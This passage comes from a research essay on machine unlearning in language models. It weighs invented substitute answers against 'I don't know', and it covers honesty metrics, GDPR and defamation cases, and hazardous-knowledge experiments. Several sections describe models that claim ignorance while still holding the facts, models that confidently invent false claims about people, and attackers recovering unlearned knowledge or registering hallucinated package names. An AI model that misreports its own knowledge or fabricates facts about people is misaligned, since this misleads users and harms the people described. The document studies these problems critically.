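This result depends on TOFU's retrained model, which gives definite answers to questions about people it never encountered. More generally, suppose a model abstains on a share $b$ of questions about removed people and a share $a$ of questions about people it never encountered. After one abstention, the odds that the person was removed are $b/a$ times what they were before.

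Suppose an outsider has a list of unfamiliar names and knows that the developer removed one in a hundred. If $b$ is 84% and $a$ is 2%, an abstention raises the probability of removal from 1% to about 30%. If $a$ is 80%, the probability stays at about 1%. An abstention therefore stands out if the model usually invents answers about strangers, but not if it usually abstains, in which case a confabulation would stand out.

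Confabulation can also hide a removal only if the person could plausibly have been missing from the training data. If a chatbot can't identify Stephen King, most people will notice a problem, whether it answers "I don't know" or calls him a Scottish painter. The privacy argument is therefore a reason for a model to treat removed people the same way as people who were never in its training data. It favours confabulation only if the model already confabulates about them.

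### The requirement not to fabricate

One of Liu and colleagues' five criteria for successful unlearning is that the model should admit that it doesn't know instead of making things up about the forgotten person. They point out that a high rate of abstention rules out both invented answers and leaks of the truth.

They also accept that this criterion can conflict with imitating a retrained model, and present the number of replacement names they average over as a way to trade off the two goals.

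Tan and colleagues write that the assumption behind forget quality may not hold where hallucination is a concern, because a refusal, a minimal answer or even silence would be preferable. Their method, attention shifting, is meant to make the model forget without giving it a substitute. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences a language model's processing of the current one. The method first finds the important tokens by masking each token in turn and measuring how much the model's uncertainty changes, then trains the model to give the important ones less attention.

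Suppose the attention weights are 0.2 for "her", 0.5 for "father" and 0.3 for "is", and only "father" counts as important. With a suppression strength of 0.8, the weight for "father" falls to $0.5 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.1$. The weights now add up to 0.6, so dividing each by 0.6 gives 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50. The model trains toward these new weights on the forget set, while a second loss strengthens attention to important tokens in text the model should retain.

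Attention shifting had a forget quality of 0.17 when the model had to forget five authors. Tan and colleagues interpret the low score as a sign that the output no longer resembles the forgotten knowledge, but a model that remembers everything also has a low forget quality. And 0.17 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test didn't clearly separate their model from the retrained one.

GPT-4, acting as judge, found no hallucinations in the model's answers to the original questions, and a rate of 5% to 7% when the questions were reworded or contained noise. But when asked where Evelyn Desmet was born, the model answered "Nobody knows." This doesn't name a wrong city, but it is false, because her biography says she was born in Brussels. A model that has forgotten a fact can truthfully say only that it doesn't know it. Another answer in the paper becomes garbled after "Jaime was born on".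 A model with a hallucination rate of zero can therefore still give answers that don't admit ignorance, and Liu and colleagues' criterion also requires that admission.

### When is "I don't know" honest?

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, define honesty for unlearned models in more detail. A model is dishonest about the forgotten subject if it confidently reproduces the forgotten fact or invents a substitute for it. It is also dishonest if it says it doesn't know, then abandons this position when the user rephrases the question or gently asks again. They name Eldan and Russinovich's method as an example of substitution, and argue that a made-up replacement misleads a user more than admitting uncertainty would.

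This judgment follows from their definition rather than their tests, since none of the nine methods they tested uses relabeling. They did find made-up answers without it. After unlearning with RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activity, a model made up a description when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks.

Their main score for free-form questions is the share of questions that the model declines both times it is asked. If it declines 80 out of 100 questions, and declines 60 of those when asked again, the first decline rate is 0.80 and the stability is $60/80 = 0.75$. The score is the product of the two, 0.60.

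Gu, Du and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. Some models trained with gradient ascent chose it often, but they also often chose the extra option when its text was "I like the weather in California." When the researchers shuffled the options, the high rates fell toward chance, so the models had mostly been choosing a position in the list rather than admitting ignorance.

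A refusal can also hide knowledge. One model trained to refuse declined many open-ended questions about hazardous biology but still did well on multiple-choice questions about it. If a model still has a fact, "I don't know" is false. "I can't discuss this person" would be true whether or not the fact is gone, but an outsider might infer from it that someone had asked for the removal. A developer who has ruled out confabulation may therefore still have to choose between wording that is honest and wording that keeps the request secret.

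Gu, Du and colleagues propose ReVa, which further trains a model unlearned with RMU to acknowledge its ignorance. ReVa's rate of declining twice was nearly double that of the next best method. However, Deeb and Roger recovered most of the facts they tested from models unlearned with RMU. ReVa may therefore produce a model that consistently claims ignorance while still having the knowledge, which Gu, Du and colleagues would not consider honest.

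### A "gold standard" that repeats itself

Other reference models are easy to mistake for a retrained one. The "Gold-standard" model in *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for example, was unlearned with TOFU's original questions and answers. Kim and colleagues use it to test CONFS, their method for building a forget set without access to the training data. CONFS prompts the model for all its information about a person, turns the claims into questions, and drops those the model answers inconsistently.

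One test question asks what Hsiao Yun-Hwa identifies as in terms of gender. The dataset's answer is that she is part of the LGBTQ+ community. The unlearned models answered as follows:

| Forget set used for unlearning | Answer |
|---|---|
| TOFU's original questions ("Gold-standard") | Her name is "a term used to identify the gender of a person", followed by repetition |
| CONFS without the consistency check | She "identifies as a female" |
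| Full CONFS | It is not clear whether she identifies as a gender |

Kim and colleagues consider the last answer the best and call the one about being female a fabrication. The ranking could be different if the standard is a retrained model. In Mekala and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o mini rated all of the retrained model's answers about the 20 forgotten authors coherent, so a retrained model would be unlikely to repeat itself like the "Gold-standard" one. A definite guess such as "female" may well be closer to what it would say.

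The guess may not be false. The dataset's answer doesn't specify her gender, and the model already used "her" before unlearning. This is only one question, with one answer from each model, so it is weak evidence of how often each forget set leads to inventions. But Kim and colleagues used only suppression and refusal losses, so the model made a definite personal claim without relabeling.

CONFS includes false statements that the model repeats consistently, because a user would still see them. Oddly, if relabeling taught a model to say every time that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a florist, CONFS would put that claim in the next forget set.

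### One question, judged by each standard

Mekala and colleagues leave open whether an unlearned model should say "I don't know" or behave like a retrained model that may hallucinate. They suggest that developers remove the sensitive knowledge first and then adapt the model to the behaviour they want. For the question about the father's profession, the standards give these results:

| Answer | Imitating TOFU's retrained model | Imitating a retrained model taught to abstain | Not fabricating and admitting ignorance |
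|---|---|---|---|
| "A civil engineer" (true) | Acceptable as an occasional lucky guess | Acceptable, but rarely | Fails |
| "A florist" | Acceptable as one guess among several | Acceptable, but rarely | Fails |
| "I don't know" | Unexpected | Expected | Passes if the fact is gone |
| Gibberish | Unexpected | Unexpected | Fails |

A tester can reject "a florist" as a fabrication after one conversation. To judge it against a retrained model, the tester would also need to know how often the retrained model produces that answer.

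## Who can be harmed by a false replacement answer, and when might one be tolerable?

Benchmarks measure whether a model has forgotten something, but not what happens when someone believes its false replacement answers. The consequences depend on who asks and about what. Researchers have mostly tried unlearning on novels, personal facts and hazardous technical knowledge, and the risks of a false answer differ for each.

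### Novels

Readers and students are most likely to rely on an answer about a novel, and they usually lose little if it is wrong. noyb, an organisation that brings data-protection cases, suggests in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) that errors may be tolerable when a student uses a chatbot for homework. A student who writes that Harry Potter's best friends are a talking cat and a dragon will lose some marks.

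A false answer can also deny an author credit for their work. The Harry Potter model attributed the series to Terry Pratchett in one conversation and one of the books to Chris Moriarty in another. A rights holder who doesn't want a model to recite a book gains nothing from such a misattribution, because an admission of ignorance would protect the text just as well.

A story in which Ron and Hermione play basketball doesn't misinform anyone, so a developer could accept substitute answers in a product for writing stories and avoid them in one that answers factual questions. That separation is harder to maintain for a model that anyone can download, like the one Eldan and Russinovich released, because its developers can't control what other people build with it.

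If false answers spread from the forgotten book to related subjects, as Ye and colleagues suspect, they could also misinform readers of other fantasy novels.

### People who ask to be forgotten

A private person may ask a developer to remove their details because they don't want strangers to read about them. If the developer uses relabeling, strangers may read false details instead. The error then harms the person who made the request, who may never find out about it.

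Two parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, apply here. Article 17 lets people have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company no longer needs it for its original purpose. It has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression, so a famous novelist might not be able to have his data removed from a chatbot. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

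Suppose Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author from TOFU, were a real person living in the EU. She asks a developer to erase her father's profession, and the developer trains the model to call him a florist. Even if this erases the true profession, the model now makes a false statement about her family, which gives her grounds for a second complaint. If the developer relabels again, the model might give him another false profession. Her father also has a right to accurate data, though he made no request. Training the model to say "I don't know" would avoid this particular problem.

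No regulator seems to have ruled on such a case, but noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over personal details that ChatGPT invented without any unlearning. The first, filed in April 2024, was about a wrong date of birth. Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner who founded noyb, told Fortune (2024) that he was the person whose birth date ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the false date. The company said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him.

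Relabeling could in principle change just the date, but it would replace one wrong date with another. That wouldn't resolve noyb's complaint that ChatGPT kept giving a false date when it could have told users it didn't have the information.

The second complaint is much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. As noyb (2025) reports, ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes were invented, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. True details make a false story more believable, and a relabeled model could produce a similar mixture if it still retains some of the facts.

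The Holmen case also shows why choosing harmless targets isn't enough to make relabeling safe. Even if a developer removes every alternative answer that mentions a crime, the relabeled model may still invent a damaging story. AltPO's sample answer about an actor and a military officer suggests that a relabeled model can produce claims that aren't in its targets.

noyb asked the Norwegian data-protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the story and "fine-tune" its model to give accurate results about Holmen. This is the reverse of relabeling, which fine-tunes a model to give inaccurate ones. ChatGPT has since gained the ability to search the web and no longer calls him a murderer, but Dawn (2025) reports noyb's view that the false information remains in the system.

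Both complaints are still open. The Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that it couldn't decide the first one alone, and the Irish authority assigned it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. That complaint is listed as pending more than two years after it was filed, in noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*. The Irish authority is now also the lead authority for the Holmen complaint, which noyb lists as pending more than 18 months after filing it.

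European authorities have given little guidance. Their ChatGPT taskforce's report (EDPB, 2024) covers accuracy and people's rights over their data, but Cross-Border Data Forum notes that it contains only preliminary views.

### When a false answer damages someone's reputation

A false statement that harms no one's reputation can still break the GDPR's accuracy rule, but it isn't defamatory. Few people would think less of Hsiao Yun-Hwa because her father sold flowers, so most replacement answers like those in TOFU wouldn't support a defamation claim.

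In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia decided Walters v. OpenAI, one of the first cases about a chatbot. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it generated a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement in the suit. Walters sued OpenAI and lost. Goldman describes three grounds for the decision in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

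The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors, and Riehl knew that ChatGPT's information ended before the lawsuit began. He also testified that he didn't believe the claim at first and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

The second ground was that Walters hadn't shown fault. The court treated him as a public figure on this subject, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The court found no malice, partly because OpenAI had made great efforts to reduce hallucination. It also found no negligence, because in its view a publisher isn't negligent merely for knowing it can make mistakes.

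The third ground was that Walters admitted he had suffered no damage. Goldman considers Walters's claim so weak that the decision offers limited guidance for other cases.

Relabeling would probably make the second ground harder for a developer to use. OpenAI could point to its efforts to prevent false statements, but a developer who relabels a person trains the model to make false statements about them. If the model repeated a training target, the developer would have known the statement was false. If the model invented something else, the developer could argue that nobody chose that statement, but would still have trained the model to invent answers about that person. Walters did not involve unlearning, so this is only a guess at how a court might apply the same reasoning.

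The first ground might not help much either, because someone who asks about a stranger's job has no cutoff date or similar clue to suggest that the answer is wrong. Tedone (2026) argues that as AI becomes part of everyday and professional decisions, courts may find it harder to assume that users doubt a chatbot.

Courts have begun to reach different results. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the case, in which a summary wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court granted an interim injunction and rejected Google's argument that users should check the facts themselves.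 According to ASIS, the court also found a disclaimer insufficient. Google has said it will appeal.

In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck proceed with claims against Google over allegations that its Bard chatbot, a predecessor of Gemini, spread false accusations of sexual assault against him (Claims Journal, 2026). The judge has not yet decided whether Google is liable, and neither case concerns unlearning.

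### Hazardous technical knowledge

When a model has unlearned a novel or facts about a person, nobody benefits if the user believes a false answer. A false answer about hazardous knowledge could be useful, because someone who wants to build a weapon might fail if the instructions are wrong. After a refusal, that person would just look elsewhere, but a convincing false answer could waste their time.

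In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether false technical documents make a model safer. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Filtering alone made the models resistant to up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text. They expected that teaching the models incorrect information would protect them further, so they added false documents to the last stage of training.

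O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence that adding false documents was better than filtering alone. The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly when the test was multiple choice, but on the other tests they were more likely to raise the models' scores than to lower them.

They suggest two reasons. The false documents were still full of biological language, which may have helped the models exploit patterns in the test questions. For example, always choosing the longest answer on the original, unfiltered questions gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The documents were also produced one by one without a shared false account, so they may have failed to give the models coherent false beliefs. Ye and colleagues found similar contradictions in invented passages about people.

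In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained smaller models to give incompetent answers to harmful requests. The training was largely ineffective against attempts to get useful answers from the models.

The main experiment tests relabeling only indirectly, because the filtered models had never learned the hazardous facts. Relabeling starts with a model that knows them, and it might lower such a model's scores more. But the true facts might also survive, and an attacker might recover them by further training. Test scores also don't measure whether an attacker would have believed a false answer or noticed the mistake. The protective effect is plausible, but these experiments give little support for relying on it.

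False replacement answers can harm legitimate users. Students, doctors and laboratory staff ask about the same organisms and chemicals as attackers do, and the model usually can't tell who is asking. An answer believable enough to mislead an attacker will also mislead a laboratory worker who wants to know how to handle a sample safely. Experts, including expert attackers, might notice the error. The people who know least about the subject are the most likely to believe it, whatever their intentions.

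Software provides a documented example of false technical answers harming ordinary users. Programmers often install packages (ready-made code from public collections), and language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, explain that an attacker can publish malicious code under one of these invented names. Anyone who follows the model's advice then installs that code.

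A false name is most dangerous when it is predictable, because an attacker has to know which name to register. Relabeling with a single substitute per question would make the name very predictable. If a developer replaced the name of a removed tool or website with an invented one, an attacker could learn the invented name by asking the model, then register it. Spracklen and colleagues didn't study relabeling, but they say similar risks exist for web addresses and other names that point to something outside the model.

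False answers about hazardous knowledge may be easiest to tolerate when few legitimate users need information on the subject and refusing to answer would clearly protect people less. Nobody has shown that both conditions hold for hazardous biology, where many questions have an ordinary medical use.

### What developers' own rules say about honesty

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Do not lie", "Express uncertainty" and "Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors" among the rules in version 2.0. In its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true and to be open about its uncertainty.

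When a model confidently invents a fact about a person it was trained to forget, it makes a factual error and expresses no uncertainty, so the answer conflicts with at least two of OpenAI's rules. It is less clear whether the answer is also a lie. If relabeling has removed the truth from the model, the model may have nothing left to contradict, and "florist" is a mistake. If the model still stores "civil engineer" but answers "florist", the answer looks more like a lie, although it is debatable whether a language model has beliefs in the sense that lying requires.

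In either case, the developer knew that the training targets were false. Rules about a model's conduct don't settle whether a developer may train it on falsehoods, but a company that did so would find it hard to get the model to follow those rules. The relabeling experiments used openly available models such as Llama and Mistral, so they don't show what OpenAI or Anthropic do with their own models.

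### Filtering out uncertain answers

Mekala and colleagues propose withholding answers that the model gives with low certainty. The user would see an abstention where the model would have written "florist".

The trade-off in filtering out false answers depends heavily on how often people ask about forgotten subjects. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot receives a million questions, 100 of them about people it was made to forget. A filter withholds 90% of the false answers about those people and 5% of the answers about everything else.

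| Questions about | Number | Answers withheld | Answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten people | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Everything else | 999,900 | 49,995 | 949,905 |

For every false answer it stops, the filter withholds about 556 on other subjects. If it withheld only 0.1% of answers on other subjects, that number would fall to about 11. Some of the withheld answers would have been false anyway, but many users would get no answer to questions the model could have answered correctly.

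Mekala and colleagues didn't test such a filter, so they report no real rates for comparison.

A filter also has to run alongside the model. If the developer releases the weights, other people can run the model without the filter and get the false answers.

### Teaching the model to abstain afterwards

A developer could also remove the facts by relabeling and then train the model to answer "I don't know" when asked about them. This would change the model itself, so it would still give that answer if someone else ran it.

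The usual side effect is that the model refuses questions on other subjects. Mekala and colleagues didn't test the two steps in sequence, but their results for "I don't know" targets give some idea of the effect. The table shows model utility, which was 0.62 before unlearning.

| Authors to forget | "I don't know" targets | AltPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

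Abstention training always scored lower than AltPO, but the gap varied widely. It was largest when there were only two authors to forget, so it doesn't simply grow with the number of removals.

Ye and colleagues found that, for the real people in RWKU, refusal training hurt performance on neighbouring knowledge mainly in tests that used direct questions. They attribute this to the model refusing harmless questions. If so, the model may still have much of the knowledge it appears to have lost. A user who gets a false answer may not know to look elsewhere, as they would after a needless refusal.

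Choosing the training examples is also difficult. If the developer trains the model to abstain on questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, this is just refusal training, and the relabeling has added little except a risk that some invented answers remain. If the developer instead looks for questions that the model now gets wrong, someone has to compare its answers with the true ones, so the developer would have to keep the facts that Hsiao asked it to erase, at least until the training is over.

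The extra training could also weaken the unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues tested Circuit Breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The protection quickly became ineffective, even though the Wikipedia text had nothing to do with biology. The models that had never learned the material were unaffected. Circuit Breaking differs from relabeling, but the result is a reason to repeat the forgetting tests after any abstention training.

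### Telling users that a subject was removed

A notice such as "This model's information about the Harry Potter books has been removed" would warn readers to distrust what follows. It would do little harm for a novel, because the rights holder's objection is hardly a secret and readers can look up the plot elsewhere.

A notice that some answers may be false can defeat the purpose of a private person's request by revealing that the developer removed something about that person. For hazardous knowledge, a notice protects legitimate users, but attackers can read it too, and false instructions can mislead them only if there is no such warning.

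The notice also has to appear for the right questions. A filter that looks for a name would flag questions about other people with the same name and miss questions that describe the person without naming them. OpenAI told Schrems that it could block his name only by blocking everything about him, which suggests that such filters are hard to make precise.

A general notice that some information has been removed, and that answers about those subjects may be invented, would identify nobody. But readers wouldn't know which answers it applied to, and its legal value is uncertain. The Georgia court gave weight to OpenAI's general warnings, while the Munich court found Google's disclaimer insufficient. noyb's lawyer Joakim Söderberg told AFP that a "tiny" disclaimer "clearly isn't enough" when a chatbot gives false information about a person.
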